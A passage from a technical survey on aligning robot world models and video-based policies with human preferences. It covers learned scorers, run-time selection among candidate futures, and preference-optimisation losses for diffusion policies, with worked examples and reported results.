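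Dong and colleagues tested their system by setting one attribute at a time to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and asking people to put the three resulting videos in order. They collected 2,160 questionnaires from 424 people. Average sorting accuracy was 85% when the system had learned from human labels and 74% when a script had computed the labels from the simulator's measurements. The best alternative methods reached 25% and 38%, respectively. Human labels helped most on Walker (94% against 70%) and made no difference on the humanoid, where both versions reached 66%. A few thousand labels may be enough for a simple robot. On the one-legged Hopper, cutting the number of scripted labels from 10,000 to 2,000 lowered performance by about 1%, and cutting it to 500 lowered it by 16%.

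A cup-serving robot might have settings for speed, tilt and the distance between the fingers and the water. A guest in a hurry could raise only the speed. But someone has to name the attributes in advance, and the wording affects what the scale measures. The instructions for stride told workers to choose the weaker side if the robot was falling or shaking, so a user who set stride low to get short steps might get unsteady ones.

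### When the user answers

The person a robot serves water to is the best judge of how to serve it, but few users will watch hundreds of clips. Tian and colleagues designed their method, RAPL, for cases where users give only a few answers. An ordinary scorer must learn from those answers both which parts of the image matter and how much each should count. In one of their simulated tasks, such a scorer trained on 150 rankings relied heavily on irrelevant areas, such as the robot arm and the background.

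RAPL uses the human answers only to adjust the image encoder, a network that turns each frame into a short list of numbers. The user ranks three videos, $i$, $j$ and $k$, from best to worst. Training takes the best one as a reference and adjusts the encoder so that $j$ lies closer to it than $k$ does:

$$P(j \text{ closer to } i \text{ than } k) = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}}}{e^{-d_{ij}} + e^{-d_{ik}}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with distances in place of scores. The distance $d$ is computed by optimal transport, which matches the frames of one video to the frames of the other so that the total difference between matched frames is as small as possible. Because any frame can match any other, a video doesn't count as very different just because the robot started a second later. Once the encoder is trained, a new video's score is the negative of its distance from a video the user likes, so closer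 videos score higher.

Tian and colleagues asked a user for 20 rankings for each task on a real robot arm. The user wanted the robot to take a cup by its handle, to hold a bag of chips by the edge to avoid crushing them, and to pick up a fork by the handle and place it gently in a bowl. RAPL then ranked 200 more sets of behaviour automatically, and the researchers used those rankings to retrain the policy. Afterwards, the user graded the robot's behaviour as good or bad in 15 random arrangements of each task.

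| Share of behaviour graded good | Cup | Fork | Bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 100 rankings made by hand | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| RAPL, from 20 rankings | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary scorer, from 20 rankings | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Ordinary scorer, from 60 rankings | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The reported fivefold reduction in human labels comes from using 20 rankings instead of 100. The two approaches have the same average across the three tasks, 0.67, but RAPL did worse on the fork. With 15 trials, a difference of 0.1 is only one or two successes, so the results support a large reduction but don't establish its exact size. At the pace Tian and colleagues reported, 20 rankings take about a tenth of a day, which a builder could reasonably ask of each user.

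Answers collected for one robot may also be useful for another. In a simulation where a program stood in for the user, RAPL learned from videos of one make of arm and then scored videos of another. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the true ones, compared with 0.59 on the original arm. An ordinary scorer that also switched arms reached 0.31.

### When a program or a model answers

A program can label unlimited data if somebody has already written the preference down, but such labels are of little use for finding out what people want. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Regularized Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Task Preference Alignment*, generated their labels from known rewards and from which task each motion belonged to. A motion from the requested task always ranked above one from another task, and the label reversed when the other task was requested. They gave the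 result to the diffusion model as an input and used no separate scorer.

A vision-language model can learn from people's examples of good judging to judge outcomes that nobody has a formula for. In *ROBOALIGN-R1*, Wu, Li and colleagues (May 2026) built a collection of 10,000 pairs of videos and instructions from four robot datasets. Of the videos, 1,450 were real recordings, 5,000 came from generative models, and 3,550 were recordings that a program had deliberately damaged, for instance by shuffling the frames, blurring them or cutting off the end. Trained annotators scored generated videos, and fixed rules set the scores of the damaged ones.

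The rubric has six items and a maximum of 10 points: following the instruction (3), completing the manipulation (2), obeying physics (2), and one point each for smooth motion over time, realistic contact, and outcomes that fit the robot's actions. Wu, Li and colleagues fine-tuned an open vision-language model with 8 billion parameters to reproduce these scores. This judge takes the instruction, the first frame and eight frames from the video, and writes out its reasoning before giving the six scores.

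The researchers tested the judge on 50 videos that people had scored. Its ordering matched the human scores in 87.6% of the 1,225 possible pairs, compared with 62.4% for the same model without fine-tuning and 73.8% for GPT-4.1, the best general-purpose model tested. The test videos were of the same kinds as the training videos, which favours the fine-tuned judge. The models compared all predate 2026, so the gap may be smaller now.

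The judge takes about 2.8 seconds per video, or 22 seconds for eight candidates scored one after another. Wu, Li and colleagues therefore distilled it, training a much smaller network to reproduce its scores. The smaller network takes about 20 milliseconds per video, and its scores have a correlation of 0.88 with the judge's. They contain the judge's errors as well as some new ones.

Wu, Li and colleagues used the small scorer to retrain a token-based robot world model, not a diffusion model. The model turns frames into discrete codes and predicts them one after another, as a language model predicts words. The scorer needs only a finished video and an instruction, so it could also score a diffusion model's videos. In a small blinded study, people preferred the retrained model's videos to those of iVideoGPT, an earlier token-based world model, in 66.7% of comparisons, with 10% ties. They did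 not test whether a robot performs tasks better with the retrained model.

### Predicting success is a different job

A value function estimates, from the present moment, how a task is going to turn out. Papers often use one to rank actions, so it is easily mistaken for a preference scorer. Lv, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ViVa*, which appeared in April, built one from the video model Wan 2.2. They changed the model so that it generates the robot's future joint positions and a single number in place of images. People label each training episode only as a success or a failure. At step $t$ of an episode with $T$ steps, the number it learns to predict is

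$$G_t = \begin{cases} \dfrac{T-t}{T} & \text{if the episode succeeds} \\[2ex] \dfrac{T-t}{T} + 1 & \text{if it fails} \end{cases}$$

Lower is better under this definition, although the paper's plots show the value rising with progress. The target is 0.5 halfway through a successful episode and 1.5 halfway through a failed one. If picking up the cup counts as success, the halfway target is 0.5 whether the gripper holds the handle or has its fingers in the water, so the labels express no preference between the two grasps. If the grasp with the fingers inside slips less often, the value function will rate it as better.

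Lv and colleagues used ViVa to improve a policy on three real tasks: folding a shirt, packing a box and tidying a paper roll. Average success was 40% with imitation alone, 63.3% when a vision-language model supplied the values, and 80% when ViVa did. ViVa's predictions moved in the right direction at every error that people had marked in the shirt-folding test episodes, and at 61% of those marked in box packing.

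A preference can be built into a value function by making it part of the definition of success. Lv and colleagues counted a shirt as folded only if the fold was neat and the shirt was back in its basket within 300 seconds. A builder could also label every grasp with the fingers in the water as a failure. The value function would then score such grasps low, but a wet finger and a spilled cup would get the same training label. Using two scorers avoids this problem, with the value function estimating whether a plan will work and the preference scorer ranking the plans that probably will.

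### What a video does not show

Force, heat and weight are mostly invisible in video. A video of a robot picking up a bag of chips shows where the gripper holds it, and perhaps how the bag bulges, but not the pressure on the chips. From the side, a full mug looks much like an empty one, and hot water may look like cold. Raters can judge only what they see, so they may mistake slow motion for gentle handling. A scorer trained on their answers would then reward slow motion even when the gripper was squeezing hard enough to crack a cup.

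When a real robot moves a cup, a builder can show raters the force readings beside the video, or ask somebody who handled the cup afterwards. A generated video has no such measurements because no physical contact took place, so it is safer to limit the grip force in the motor controller and to put known facts, such as "the water is very hot", in the instruction given to both the raters and the scorer.

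Sampled frames can miss brief events. Eight evenly spaced frames from a 5-second video are about 0.7 seconds apart, so a touch lasting 0.2 seconds would fall between them roughly 70% of the time. Wu, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may miss momentary contact. A person who watches the full clip is more likely to notice it, especially in slow motion.

### Clean pictures and divided opinions

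Raters may also prefer a clean picture to a correct one. Scores that Wu, Li and colleagues published for other video models suggest how this could happen even with a careful rubric. HunyuanVideo scored 0.96 out of 1 for realistic contact but only 0.40 out of 2 for completing the task, while Stable Video Diffusion XT scored 0.36 and 0.98. HunyuanVideo still has the higher total, 4.92 against 4.28, so a builder who kept only the totals would favour the model that is worse at showing the task completed.

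The damaged training videos could bias a judge in the same direction. The rubric has no item for sharpness, so any points the rules deduct for blur must come from items such as physics or task completion. One way to check for this bias is to include pairs in which the sharper video shows the wrong grasp and the blurrier video shows the right one, and see whether the raters and the judge choose the blurrier video.

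People can also disagree for good reasons. Suppose 60 of 100 guests want the robot to hold the cup by its handle, and 40 want it to hold the body so that they can take the handle. The fitted scores differ by about 0.41, and a system that always picks the higher-scoring outcome will hold the cup by its handle for all 100 guests. Collecting more answers only makes the estimate of that difference more precise.

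Recording who gave each answer reveals where people disagree, and showing some pairs to the same person twice helps separate real differences from carelessness. If each person answers consistently but people differ from one another, the builder can train a scorer for each user from a few rankings, as RAPL makes plausible, or provide settings like AlignDiff's. Dong and colleagues found no significant difference in how accurately men and women, or people with and without experience of AI, sorted the videos. That is some evidence that these groups judge speed or stride alike, but they might still prefer different speeds.

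### Rules that a score should not outweigh

A rule such as "never touch a person's face" does not belong in a preference score, because a score trades one thing against another. One of the simulated tasks of Tian and colleagues had an off-limits zone, and the true reward at each step was

$$r = -\,d_{\text{goal}} - 2\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{object too close to the zone}]$$

where $d_{\text{goal}}$ is the object's distance from the goal and the last term is 2 whenever the object comes too close to the zone. If one step through the zone shortens the route enough to reduce the summed distance by 3, crossing scores one point higher than going around. That may be acceptable for a patch of kitchen counter. With a face in place of the zone, it would mean that a sufficiently quick delivery justifies hitting the guest.

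A larger penalty only raises the price. In a learned scorer nobody sets the penalty directly, since it comes from the comparisons, and if the clips seldom showed the arm near a face, it may be small. A constraint removes the forbidden futures before any scores are compared:

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau\,:\,h(\tau)=0} r(\tau)$$

Here $h(\tau)$ is 1 if the future breaks the rule and 0 otherwise. Suppose a quick handle grasp scores 2.1 but brushes the guest's cheek, and a slower route scores 0.4. The system takes the slower route. If every candidate breaks the rule, the robot stays still.

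A judge that sees only eight frames of a generated future can miss the arm brushing a cheek, and the real arm may not follow the generated one. The robot's controller should therefore also enforce the constraint, for example by keeping a minimum distance between the arm and any face its sensors detect, whichever future the system has chosen. Builders should keep such constraints few, because each one removes candidate futures. A rule against spilling a single drop could leave the robot with no permitted action, so it is better to treat avoiding small spills as a preference.

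## Choosing among candidate futures at run time

A robot that has several candidate futures and a scorer can choose among them without any change to the model that generated them. When the candidates come from a fixed policy, engineers call this policy steering. The policy proposes $N$ action plans, and the robot executes the one whose outcome has the highest expected score:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \,\in\, \{a^{(1)},\dots,a^{(N)}\}} \; \mathbb{E}_{o' \sim p(\cdot \mid o,\,a)}\big[R(o', c)\big]$$

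Here $o$ is the current observation, $c$ is the instruction, $p$ is the world model's distribution over what the camera would show next, and $R$ is the scorer.

The expected score matters because the same commands can turn out well or badly. Suppose a quick handle grasp ends well in 80% of predictions, for a score of 1, and spills the water in the other 20%, for a score of −3. Its expected score is 0.2. A slower grasp never spills but scores only 0.6 because the guest has to wait. The slower grasp is better, but a system that generates only one prediction per plan will choose the quick one 80% of the time. Generating several predictions per plan and averaging their scores avoids this mistake but takes longer.

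### Proposing, predicting, scoring and executing

In each cycle, the policy proposes plans, the world model predicts their results, the scorer compares them, and the robot executes some or all of the best-scoring plan. If the policy draws only as many plans as the system can check, the system may waste most of its checks on near copies. Wu and colleagues drew 100 plans from their diffusion policy, sorted them into six groups of similar motions and used the average of each group as a candidate. Averaging is fairly safe here because the motions within a group resemble one another. If the policy grips the handle in only one draw in ten, six direct draws will miss that grasp 53% of the time, while 100 draws will almost never miss it. Grouping can then include the rare grasp among the six candidates.

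Plan length also affects how well the scorer can tell plans apart. In *DREAMSTEER*, Cui, Arnaud and colleagues (2026) found that predictions one control step ahead looked too similar to rank reliably, so they compared chunks of ten steps. Longer predictions show clearer differences, but the world model is also more likely to get them wrong.

### Describing each outcome in words

A vision-language model can infer that a guest won't want a robot's fingers in the water. But an action plan is a list of gripper positions and rotations, which has little in common with the text and images the model was trained on. So in FOREWARN, a system by Wu and colleagues, a world model first predicts what the plan will do, and the vision-language model judges the predicted result instead of interpreting the plan itself.

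FOREWARN uses a diffusion policy, but its predictor is DreamerV3, a recurrent world model that works in compressed (latent) states. The researchers trained it on 300 recordings per task, including the policy's failures as well as its successes.

To turn these states into text, the researchers replaced the image-processing part of an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with the world model. A single linear layer converts each latent state into the form the language model uses for a word. The system keeps every fourth of the 64 predicted states, so each plan becomes a sequence of 16. The researchers described each training recording by hand, such as "the robot grasps the cup by the handle", and fine-tuned the language model to produce these descriptions from the predicted states.

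At run time, the model describes the outcome of each of the six plans. The system then gives the same model the six descriptions and the user's instruction, and prompts it to pick the best plan. This makes selection a multiple-choice question about text, which language models handle well.

Wu and colleagues checked the descriptions against what the robot did. FOREWARN's descriptions were correct 87% of the time for the cup and 75% for a bag of chips. When they fine-tuned the same language model to describe outcomes directly from the commands, without a world model, it was correct 37% of the time for the cup and 36% for the chips. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, described 61% of the cup outcomes correctly from real footage and 36% from the world model's predicted images, often misidentifying which part of the object the gripper had touched. A current model may do better, but a builder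 should run this check before trusting any model to compare grasps.

The researchers then tested the whole system on a real arm, with 20 trials for each task and instruction. They compared it with a classifier that took in the same predicted states and had learned to label each as a success or a failure.

| Success rate | Cup | Bag | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction: policy alone | 30% | 20% | 10% |
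| Original instruction: classifier | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Original instruction: FOREWARN | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| New instruction: policy alone | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| New instruction: classifier | 0% | 10% | 20% |
| New instruction: FOREWARN | 80% | 70% | 60% |

The classifier did just as well as FOREWARN on the original instructions, but did worse when the researchers changed what the user wanted. With oil on the cup's handle, the classifier failed all 20 trials because it had learned which outcomes were successes under the old instruction. FOREWARN's descriptions stay the same when the instruction changes, but the language model can draw a different conclusion from them. For the bag, the new instruction was to avoid dropping it, which made squeezing the middle better than holding an edge.

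This flexibility is limited because the choice depends only on what the descriptions include. If the training descriptions included where the gripper held the cup but not how fast it moved, a guest's request for slow movement would have no effect. Wu and colleagues traced most of FOREWARN's remaining failures to inaccurate predictions by the world model.

Each decision takes 3.7 seconds, of which predicting the six outcomes takes 0.1, describing them 1.3, and choosing one 2.3. A smaller language model would therefore save far more time than a faster world model.

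### One model for proposing, predicting and scoring

In January 2026, researchers at NVIDIA and Stanford showed in *Cosmos Policy* that a single video diffusion model can do all three jobs. They started with a 2-billion-parameter video model that generates a sequence of compressed frames, kept its architecture, and put other kinds of information into some of the frames. For a robot with three cameras, the sequence contains the current joint positions and camera images, then an action chunk, then the future joint positions and images, and then a value for that predicted future.

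An action chunk contains far fewer numbers than a compressed image. The program rescales these numbers to lie between −1 and 1 and repeats them until they fill a frame. To read a generated chunk, it averages the copies and converts the result back into commands.

The model's role depends on which frames start as noise. If only the current joint positions and images are clean, it generates actions and works as a policy. If the action chunk is also clean, it predicts the consequences and works as a world model. If everything except the value is clean, it works as a value function. Half of each training batch trains the model as a policy, a quarter as a world model and a quarter as a value function.

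All 185 demonstrations for the real robot were successful, so they contained little information about failure. For example, the model could fail to predict that the robot would lose its grip on the slider of a ziplock bag. The researchers therefore collected 648 recordings of policies attempting the tasks, of which 505 came from earlier tests of their own policy and its competitors and 143 were new recordings of the bag task. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on these recordings, mainly to improve its predictions and values. The original model still proposes the actions, and the copy evaluates them.

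For each decision, the original model proposes eight action chunks. The copy generates three futures for each chunk and five value estimates for each future, or 15 values per chunk. The system checks whether most of the 15 predict success or failure, then averages only the values on the majority side.

This "majority mean" protects against stray estimates, but it can hide a real risk. Suppose nine of a proposal's 15 values are 0.9 and six are 0.1. The ordinary mean is 0.58, but the majority mean is 0.9, so the proposal is chosen over one whose 15 values are all 0.7. That choice is right if the six low values are errors, but wrong if they reflect a real 40% chance of dropping the cup, because the selection formula requires the ordinary mean.

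Planning raised the average score by 12.5 points out of 100 on two hard tasks, putting candies in a bowl and putting a candy in a ziplock bag, with starting positions chosen to be difficult. The score measures how much of each task the robot completed, so a robot that opens the bag but drops the candy still gets partial credit. Estimating values directly from the current images and proposed actions, without predicting a future, was less effective. This suggests that predicting the future was worth the extra computation, at least with this amount of data.

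Each planned decision takes 4.9 seconds on eight data-centre graphics processors and produces 2 seconds of motion, so the robot moves for less than a third of the time. Without planning, a decision takes 0.95 seconds on one processor.

Cosmos Policy's value measures only task completion. A builder could add a preference scorer for the predicted images, but the images show only the end of the 2-second chunk. If the arm passed in front of a guest's face after one second and was clear by the end, the scorer could not detect it from these images.

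### Improving a proposal before choosing it

Ranking can only choose among the plans as the policy proposed them. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Enhancement of Generative Robot Policies via Predictive World Modeling*, also adjusted the plans. Their method, generative predictive control, pairs a diffusion policy with a diffusion world model that predicts camera images one step at a time. It can rank a set of proposals as above, or it can take one proposal and improve it by following the gradient of the score:

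$$a_{\ell+1} = a_\ell + \eta\, \nabla_a R\big(W(o, a_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W(o, a_\ell)$ is the predicted future after $\ell$ rounds of adjustment, and $\eta$ is the step size. The gradient measures how a small change to each command would change the score. If moving the gripper slightly left would bring it closer to the handle and raise the score, the next version of the plan moves it left.

The score must depend on the plan, not on random variation in the prediction. Qi and colleagues therefore set the starting noise to zero every time, and found that the gradient method failed without this step. The drawback is that each plan has only one predicted outcome, so the predictions cannot show that a quick grasp sometimes spills.

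The scorer must also be differentiable, meaning that a small change in the picture produces a small, computable change in the score. A small neural network can meet this requirement, but a vision-language model asked to pick the best of several images can't easily do so. The researchers used GPT-4o only for ranking.

They compared the options on a simulated version of the T-block task. The score is the overlap between the block and the target, averaged over 100 starting positions.

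| Method | Overlap | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 0.642 | 0.5 |
| Best of 50 | 0.698 | 5.8 |
| Best of 100 | 0.739 | 11.7 |
| One proposal, 25 gradient steps | 0.791 | 39.1 |
| Ten proposals, 25 gradient steps each, then the best | 0.882 | 374.1 |

The most accurate method takes more than six minutes per decision, which is too slow for serving water. Ranking is also easier to speed up, because separate processors can evaluate the proposals at the same time, whereas each gradient step depends on the previous step's result. On a real robot, Qi and colleagues ranked ten proposals in about 3 seconds. Prediction took 90–95% of the computing time, unlike in FOREWARN.

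Adding proposals helps less and less. In a version of the task where the program received the block's exact position, the policy alone scored 0.812. Choosing from 100 proposals raised the score to 0.898, choosing from 1,000 raised it to 0.932, and choosing from 5,000 raised it only to 0.934. Replacing the world model with a perfect simulator would have raised the score to 0.952.

When Qi and colleagues removed the policy's proposals and used standard planning methods to search for commands instead, success fell below 20%. Training the world model on recordings of random pushing as well as demonstrations raised performance by about 10%, probably because the planner has to evaluate imperfect plans that a skilled demonstrator would never try.

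### Searching over the starting noise

A planner that can change commands freely may find some for which the world model wrongly predicts a good result. Hegde, Popov and colleagues observed this in simulation in *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model* (2026). When they let a planner search directly over commands, the success rate fell to between 3% and 8% for every world model they tested. Janner and colleagues had designed Diffuser to avoid this problem.

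The planner searches over the policy's starting noise and lets the policy turn each noise sample into commands. It draws 64 samples, predicts where each would lead and keeps the best eight. It then fits a Gaussian to those eight and draws the next 64 from it, for three rounds in all. The first round is ordinary best-of-N selection with 64 candidates, and the later rounds focus on noise similar to the samples that gave good results.

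Hegde and colleagues rescaled every proposed noise vector to the usual length of a random draw. In most of the tasks, a draw consists of 35 independent standard normal numbers, so its length is nearly always close to $\sqrt{35}$, or about 5.9. The average of several good draws is much shorter, and the policy was trained on few inputs that short. Without the rescaling, success at moving a can fell from 78.8% to 23.0%.

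Noise search modestly improved average success across six simulated tasks, but it did not help on every task. Success rose from 80.4% to 87.2% at fitting a square nut onto a peg, but fell from 82.8% to 78.8% on the can task. The score was the distance between the predicted outcome and a goal taken from a demonstration, so a builder would have to supply an example of the preferred result, such as an image of the robot holding the cup by its handle.

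Noise search keeps the robot to motions that its policy can produce, which makes it safer than gradient adjustment when the world model is unreliable. Gradient adjustment can go beyond those motions, and is more useful when the policy's best proposal misses by only a centimetre.

### Adding candidates from outside the policy

Cui and colleagues designed DREAMSTEER to steer a policy in a new lab without collecting any data there. It combines three models without modifying them: the vision-language-action model π0, a world model that predicts image features, and a value model that estimates progress toward the instruction. Predicting features is fast, taking 0.59 seconds for ten steps on a consumer graphics card, where a video diffusion model takes 23 seconds.

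The candidates include five action chunks from π0 and eight simple motions, such as moving the gripper left or closing it. On four objects unfamiliar to the policy, with 20 trials each, π0 alone succeeded 23.75% of the time. Ranking π0's proposals raised the success rate to 42.5%, and adding the simple motions raised it to 66.25%.

A robot limited to the simple motions never completed a task, and choosing at random from all 13 candidates also failed every time. The simple motions help when, for example, the gripper has stopped just short of an object and none of the policy's proposals would close the gap. A robot with a good scorer can then use a simple motion and return to the policy.

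Cui and colleagues also tested a basic form of preference by checking whether the robot reached for the object the user had named when several were on the table. Steering raised accuracy from 38.75% to 56.25%, but the robot still reached for the wrong object, or for none, in the remaining trials. The researchers found that the value model sometimes ranked a worse plan higher because the outcomes looked alike from the single camera view it used.

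The scorer only needs to rank the candidate futures correctly. On short clips from another lab, the scores for predicted futures had a correlation of 0.66 with the scores for the real outcomes. That was enough to improve the robot's choices, though it leaves many pairs in the wrong order. Each decision takes about 13 seconds, roughly one second per candidate, because the program evaluates the candidates one at a time.

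### Choosing by sight and adjusting by touch

A scorer that uses only camera images cannot tell how hard the gripper is squeezing. To address this, Wu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch*, trained a world model to predict what a touch sensor and ordinary cameras would record if the robot carried out a plan. The touch sensor is a soft gel pad on the robot's fingertip with a small camera behind it, which records how the gel deforms on contact.

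The system, called ViTaL, uses the two senses one after the other. It first compares ten plans by their predicted images and picks the one that makes the most progress toward the goal, such as moving a pipette to the correct cup. It then adds some noise to the first eight actions of that plan and has the diffusion policy remove it again, while nudging the result toward a better predicted touch. The adjusted actions $a$ should score well on

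$$\log p(a \mid \bar a, o) + \beta\, R_{\text{touch}}(a)$$

where $\bar a$ is the plan chosen by sight. The first term keeps the adjusted plan close to it, and $\beta$ sets how much touch matters. Adding only a little noise also limits how far the plan can change.

The touch score measures how closely the predicted sensation matches a phrase such as "grasp lightly". A tactile encoder and a text encoder turn the sensation and the phrase into lists of numbers in a shared space, where the program can compare them. A user could therefore ask for a gentle grip in words, although the system can distinguish only the kinds of contact that its tactile encoder has learned.

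ViTaL raised overall success by 51% over the policy alone on three tasks: wiping, inserting a peg and transferring liquid with a pipette. It also did at least 33% better than steering with vision or touch alone. Adding the visual and tactile scores and picking the candidate with the highest total did at least 20% worse than ViTaL. The visual score could dominate the total, so the robot moved to the right cup and then spilled the liquid. Combining a success score with a preference score could cause the same problem, since the score that varies more between candidates will determine most choices.

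Wu, Si and colleagues also compared the scores with people's preferences, using 40 pairs of recordings for each task. On predicted futures, the visual score matched the human ordering 85% of the time and the tactile score 82%.

### Predicting only when the proposals look doubtful

Most moments of a task are easy, so a robot that spends several seconds on each wastes most of that time. *τ0-WM* describes a faster procedure. The policy proposes four action chunks, and the program adds noise to each and measures how well the policy can remove it. A chunk that resembles the policy's training data should be easier to restore. If the best chunk passes a threshold, the robot executes it without any video prediction.

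If none of the four action chunks passes, the world model generates a video of each chunk's result and estimates how much progress the chunk makes. The system then gives the most promising predicted future back to the policy as an extra input, and the policy generates a new action chunk to match it, so the robot doesn't directly execute the best of the original four.

Each method had 20 trials on each of two real tasks, with no second attempts. The policy alone succeeded in 43% of trials. The low-compute check raised this to 50%, and adding video prediction and revision raised it to 60%. With 40 trials per method, the full gain is about one and a half standard errors, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

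The low-compute check can miss people's preferences because it measures how typical a plan is. If most demonstrations put fingers inside the cup, that grasp may pass easily, and the robot will execute it without running the preference scorer, which would have rated it poorly. To avoid this, a builder would have to apply the scorer to every decision, or at least to those in which the robot is about to touch something people care about.

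The progress score uses the highest progress reached at any moment in the predicted video, so a plan that lifts the cup and then drops it could score as well as one that keeps hold of it. Using the progress at the end of the video would avoid this.

### Why the best of eight videos still fails

The simplest test of best-of-N selection comes from 1X, whose robot NEO had to pull a tissue from a box. NEO succeeded 30% of the time with one video per attempt and 45% of the time when it executed the best of eight.

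If each video had an independent 30% chance of success, at least one of eight would work with probability

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)^8 \approx 0.94$$

A perfect selector would then reach 94%, so the actual improvement from 30% to 45% is less than a quarter of what was possible. 1X gives no trial count for this comparison. With 20 trials per condition, the difference would be about one standard error, so even the direction of the effect would be uncertain. But even with so few trials, a true rate of 94% would be very unlikely to produce a result of 45%.

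One possible reason is that the eight videos tend to succeed or fail together, because the same model generates them all from the same image. Suppose the box is in a workable position 45% of the time, and two out of three videos succeed when it is. A single video then succeeds 30% of the time. A perfect selector choosing among eight videos would succeed about 45% of the time, because at least one video almost always works when the position is good and none works when it isn't. The videos that Chen and colleagues generated with Large Video Planner clustered similarly.

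The selector may also be able to reject obvious failures but not tell which of the other videos will work. Some videos showed NEO picking up the whole tissue box, and 1X found that executing visibly bad videos succeeded close to 0% of the time. Suppose two-thirds of the videos look right and 45% of those work on the real robot. Generating one video would again lead to success 30% of the time. With eight, the selector would nearly always find one that looks right, and the success rate would rise to 45%, but generating 800 would not raise it further.

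NEO can fail even when the generated video looks right, because its real hand sometimes stops short of the object or goes past it. 1X's model learned mostly from single-camera video, which contains only indirect information about depth. The resulting error is hard to detect in the generated video, so neither a person nor a vision-language model could reliably reject that video.

The selector may also make mistakes, and all of these causes could act together. A builder can separate them by executing all eight videos, putting the box back in the same place before each one. If at least one video works in nearly every box position, the candidates are good and the selector needs improvement. If all eight fail in about half of the positions, a better selector would not help there, and the builder should work on the video model or the step that extracts the commands. Executing the same video several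 times would show how much of the result is luck.

A larger $N$ is not always better. Generating more videos also gives the selector more chances to pick one that scores well only because of an error in the scorer.

### When no candidate is good

Selection can only pick a behaviour that appears in at least one candidate. Drawing more candidates helps if the policy rarely grips the handle, but not if it never does, however good the scorer is.

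The selection formula does not detect this situation, because some candidate always has the highest score. Wu and colleagues list detecting it as future work. A minimum acceptable score, set from accept-or-reject judgments, would let the robot stop or ask a person for help.

If good candidates are missing, a builder can try a clearer instruction, simple motions like those in DREAMSTEER, or gradient adjustment. These work best when the policy is already close to the right behaviour. If the robot has only learned to put its fingers inside the cup, it will probably need demonstrations of the handle grasp. If it can grip the handle but rarely does, retraining the policy on people's preferences can make that grasp common enough that the robot no longer has to search for it each time.

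## Training the generator on preferences

A robot that must generate and compare eight candidates to find a good grasp repeats that work at every decision. Retraining changes the generator's parameters once, before the robot moves, so that preferred outcomes come up more often. Direct preference optimization trains the generator on pairs of outcomes, one preferred and one rejected. In reinforcement learning, the generator produces outcomes, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

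### From comparisons to a training loss

The Bradley–Terry model gives each outcome a score $r$. A builder could fit a scorer to people's comparisons and then train the generator to produce outcomes with high scores. With nothing to hold it back, the generator would drift towards whatever the scorer overrates. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the original model, called the reference:

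$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid c)}\big[r(x,c)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is an outcome, $c$ is the scene and instruction, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The factor $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. This problem has an exact solution:

$$p^*(x\mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)\; e^{\,r(x,c)/\beta}$$

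where $Z(c)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The solution reweights what the reference already does. Suppose the reference grips the cup's handle in 30% of its draws and puts its fingers inside in 70%, and the handle grasp scores one point more. With $\beta = 1$, the share of handle grasps rises to 54%, and with $\beta = 0.25$ it rises to 96%. A grasp that the reference never produces stays at zero, whatever its score.

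Solving the same equation for the score gives

$$r(x,c) = \beta \log\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x\mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c)$$

An outcome's score therefore follows from how much more likely the best model makes it than the reference does. Rafailov and colleagues used this fact in 2023 to train language models on preferences without a separate scorer. They put the expression into the Bradley–Terry formula, where $Z(c)$ cancels because both outcomes in a pair share the same $c$, and trained the model to make people's actual choices probable:

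$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^+\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^+\mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^-\mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x^-\mid c)}\right)$$

The preferred outcome is $x^+$, the rejected one is $x^-$, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the Bradley–Terry curve.

A language model can compute these probabilities exactly, but a diffusion model can't, because countless denoising paths lead to the same finished sample. In 2023, Wallace and colleagues addressed this for image generators by comparing whole denoising paths instead of finished samples. Each step on a path is a Gaussian, so its log-probability reduces to the squared error in the noise estimate, with a minus sign and a constant. Sampling the paths would be slow, so they add noise to the finished sample and treat the result as a point on a path. They also use one random noise level at a time instead of summing over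 all of them, which gives an upper bound on the loss. *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (Shan, Fan and colleagues, 2024) takes similar steps for robot policies.

What remains is a denoising error for each sample:

$$e_\theta^{\pm} = \big\|\varepsilon^{\pm} - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t^{\pm},\,t,\,c)\big\|^2$$

A lower error means, roughly, that the model is more likely to generate that sample. In the form used by An and Zhou (2026), in *DPDP*, the loss for one pair is

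$$L_{\text{pref}} = -\log\sigma\Big(-\kappa\,\big[(e_\theta^+ - e_{\text{ref}}^+) - (e_\theta^- - e_{\text{ref}}^-)\big]\Big)$$

The scale factor $\kappa$ combines $\beta$ with the constants from the derivation. Training averages this loss over many pairs, noise levels and draws of noise. For a flow-matching model, the loss uses the error in the estimated velocity instead of the error in the estimated noise.

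### How the loss can fall while the model gets worse

Suppose $\kappa = 20$ and the reference has an error of 0.50 on both samples. Before training, the model is identical to the reference, so the bracket is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. The table shows two ways training could lower the loss.

| | Error on preferred sample | Error on rejected sample | Bracket | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
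| Before training | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| First result | 0.45 | 0.52 | −0.07 | 0.22 |
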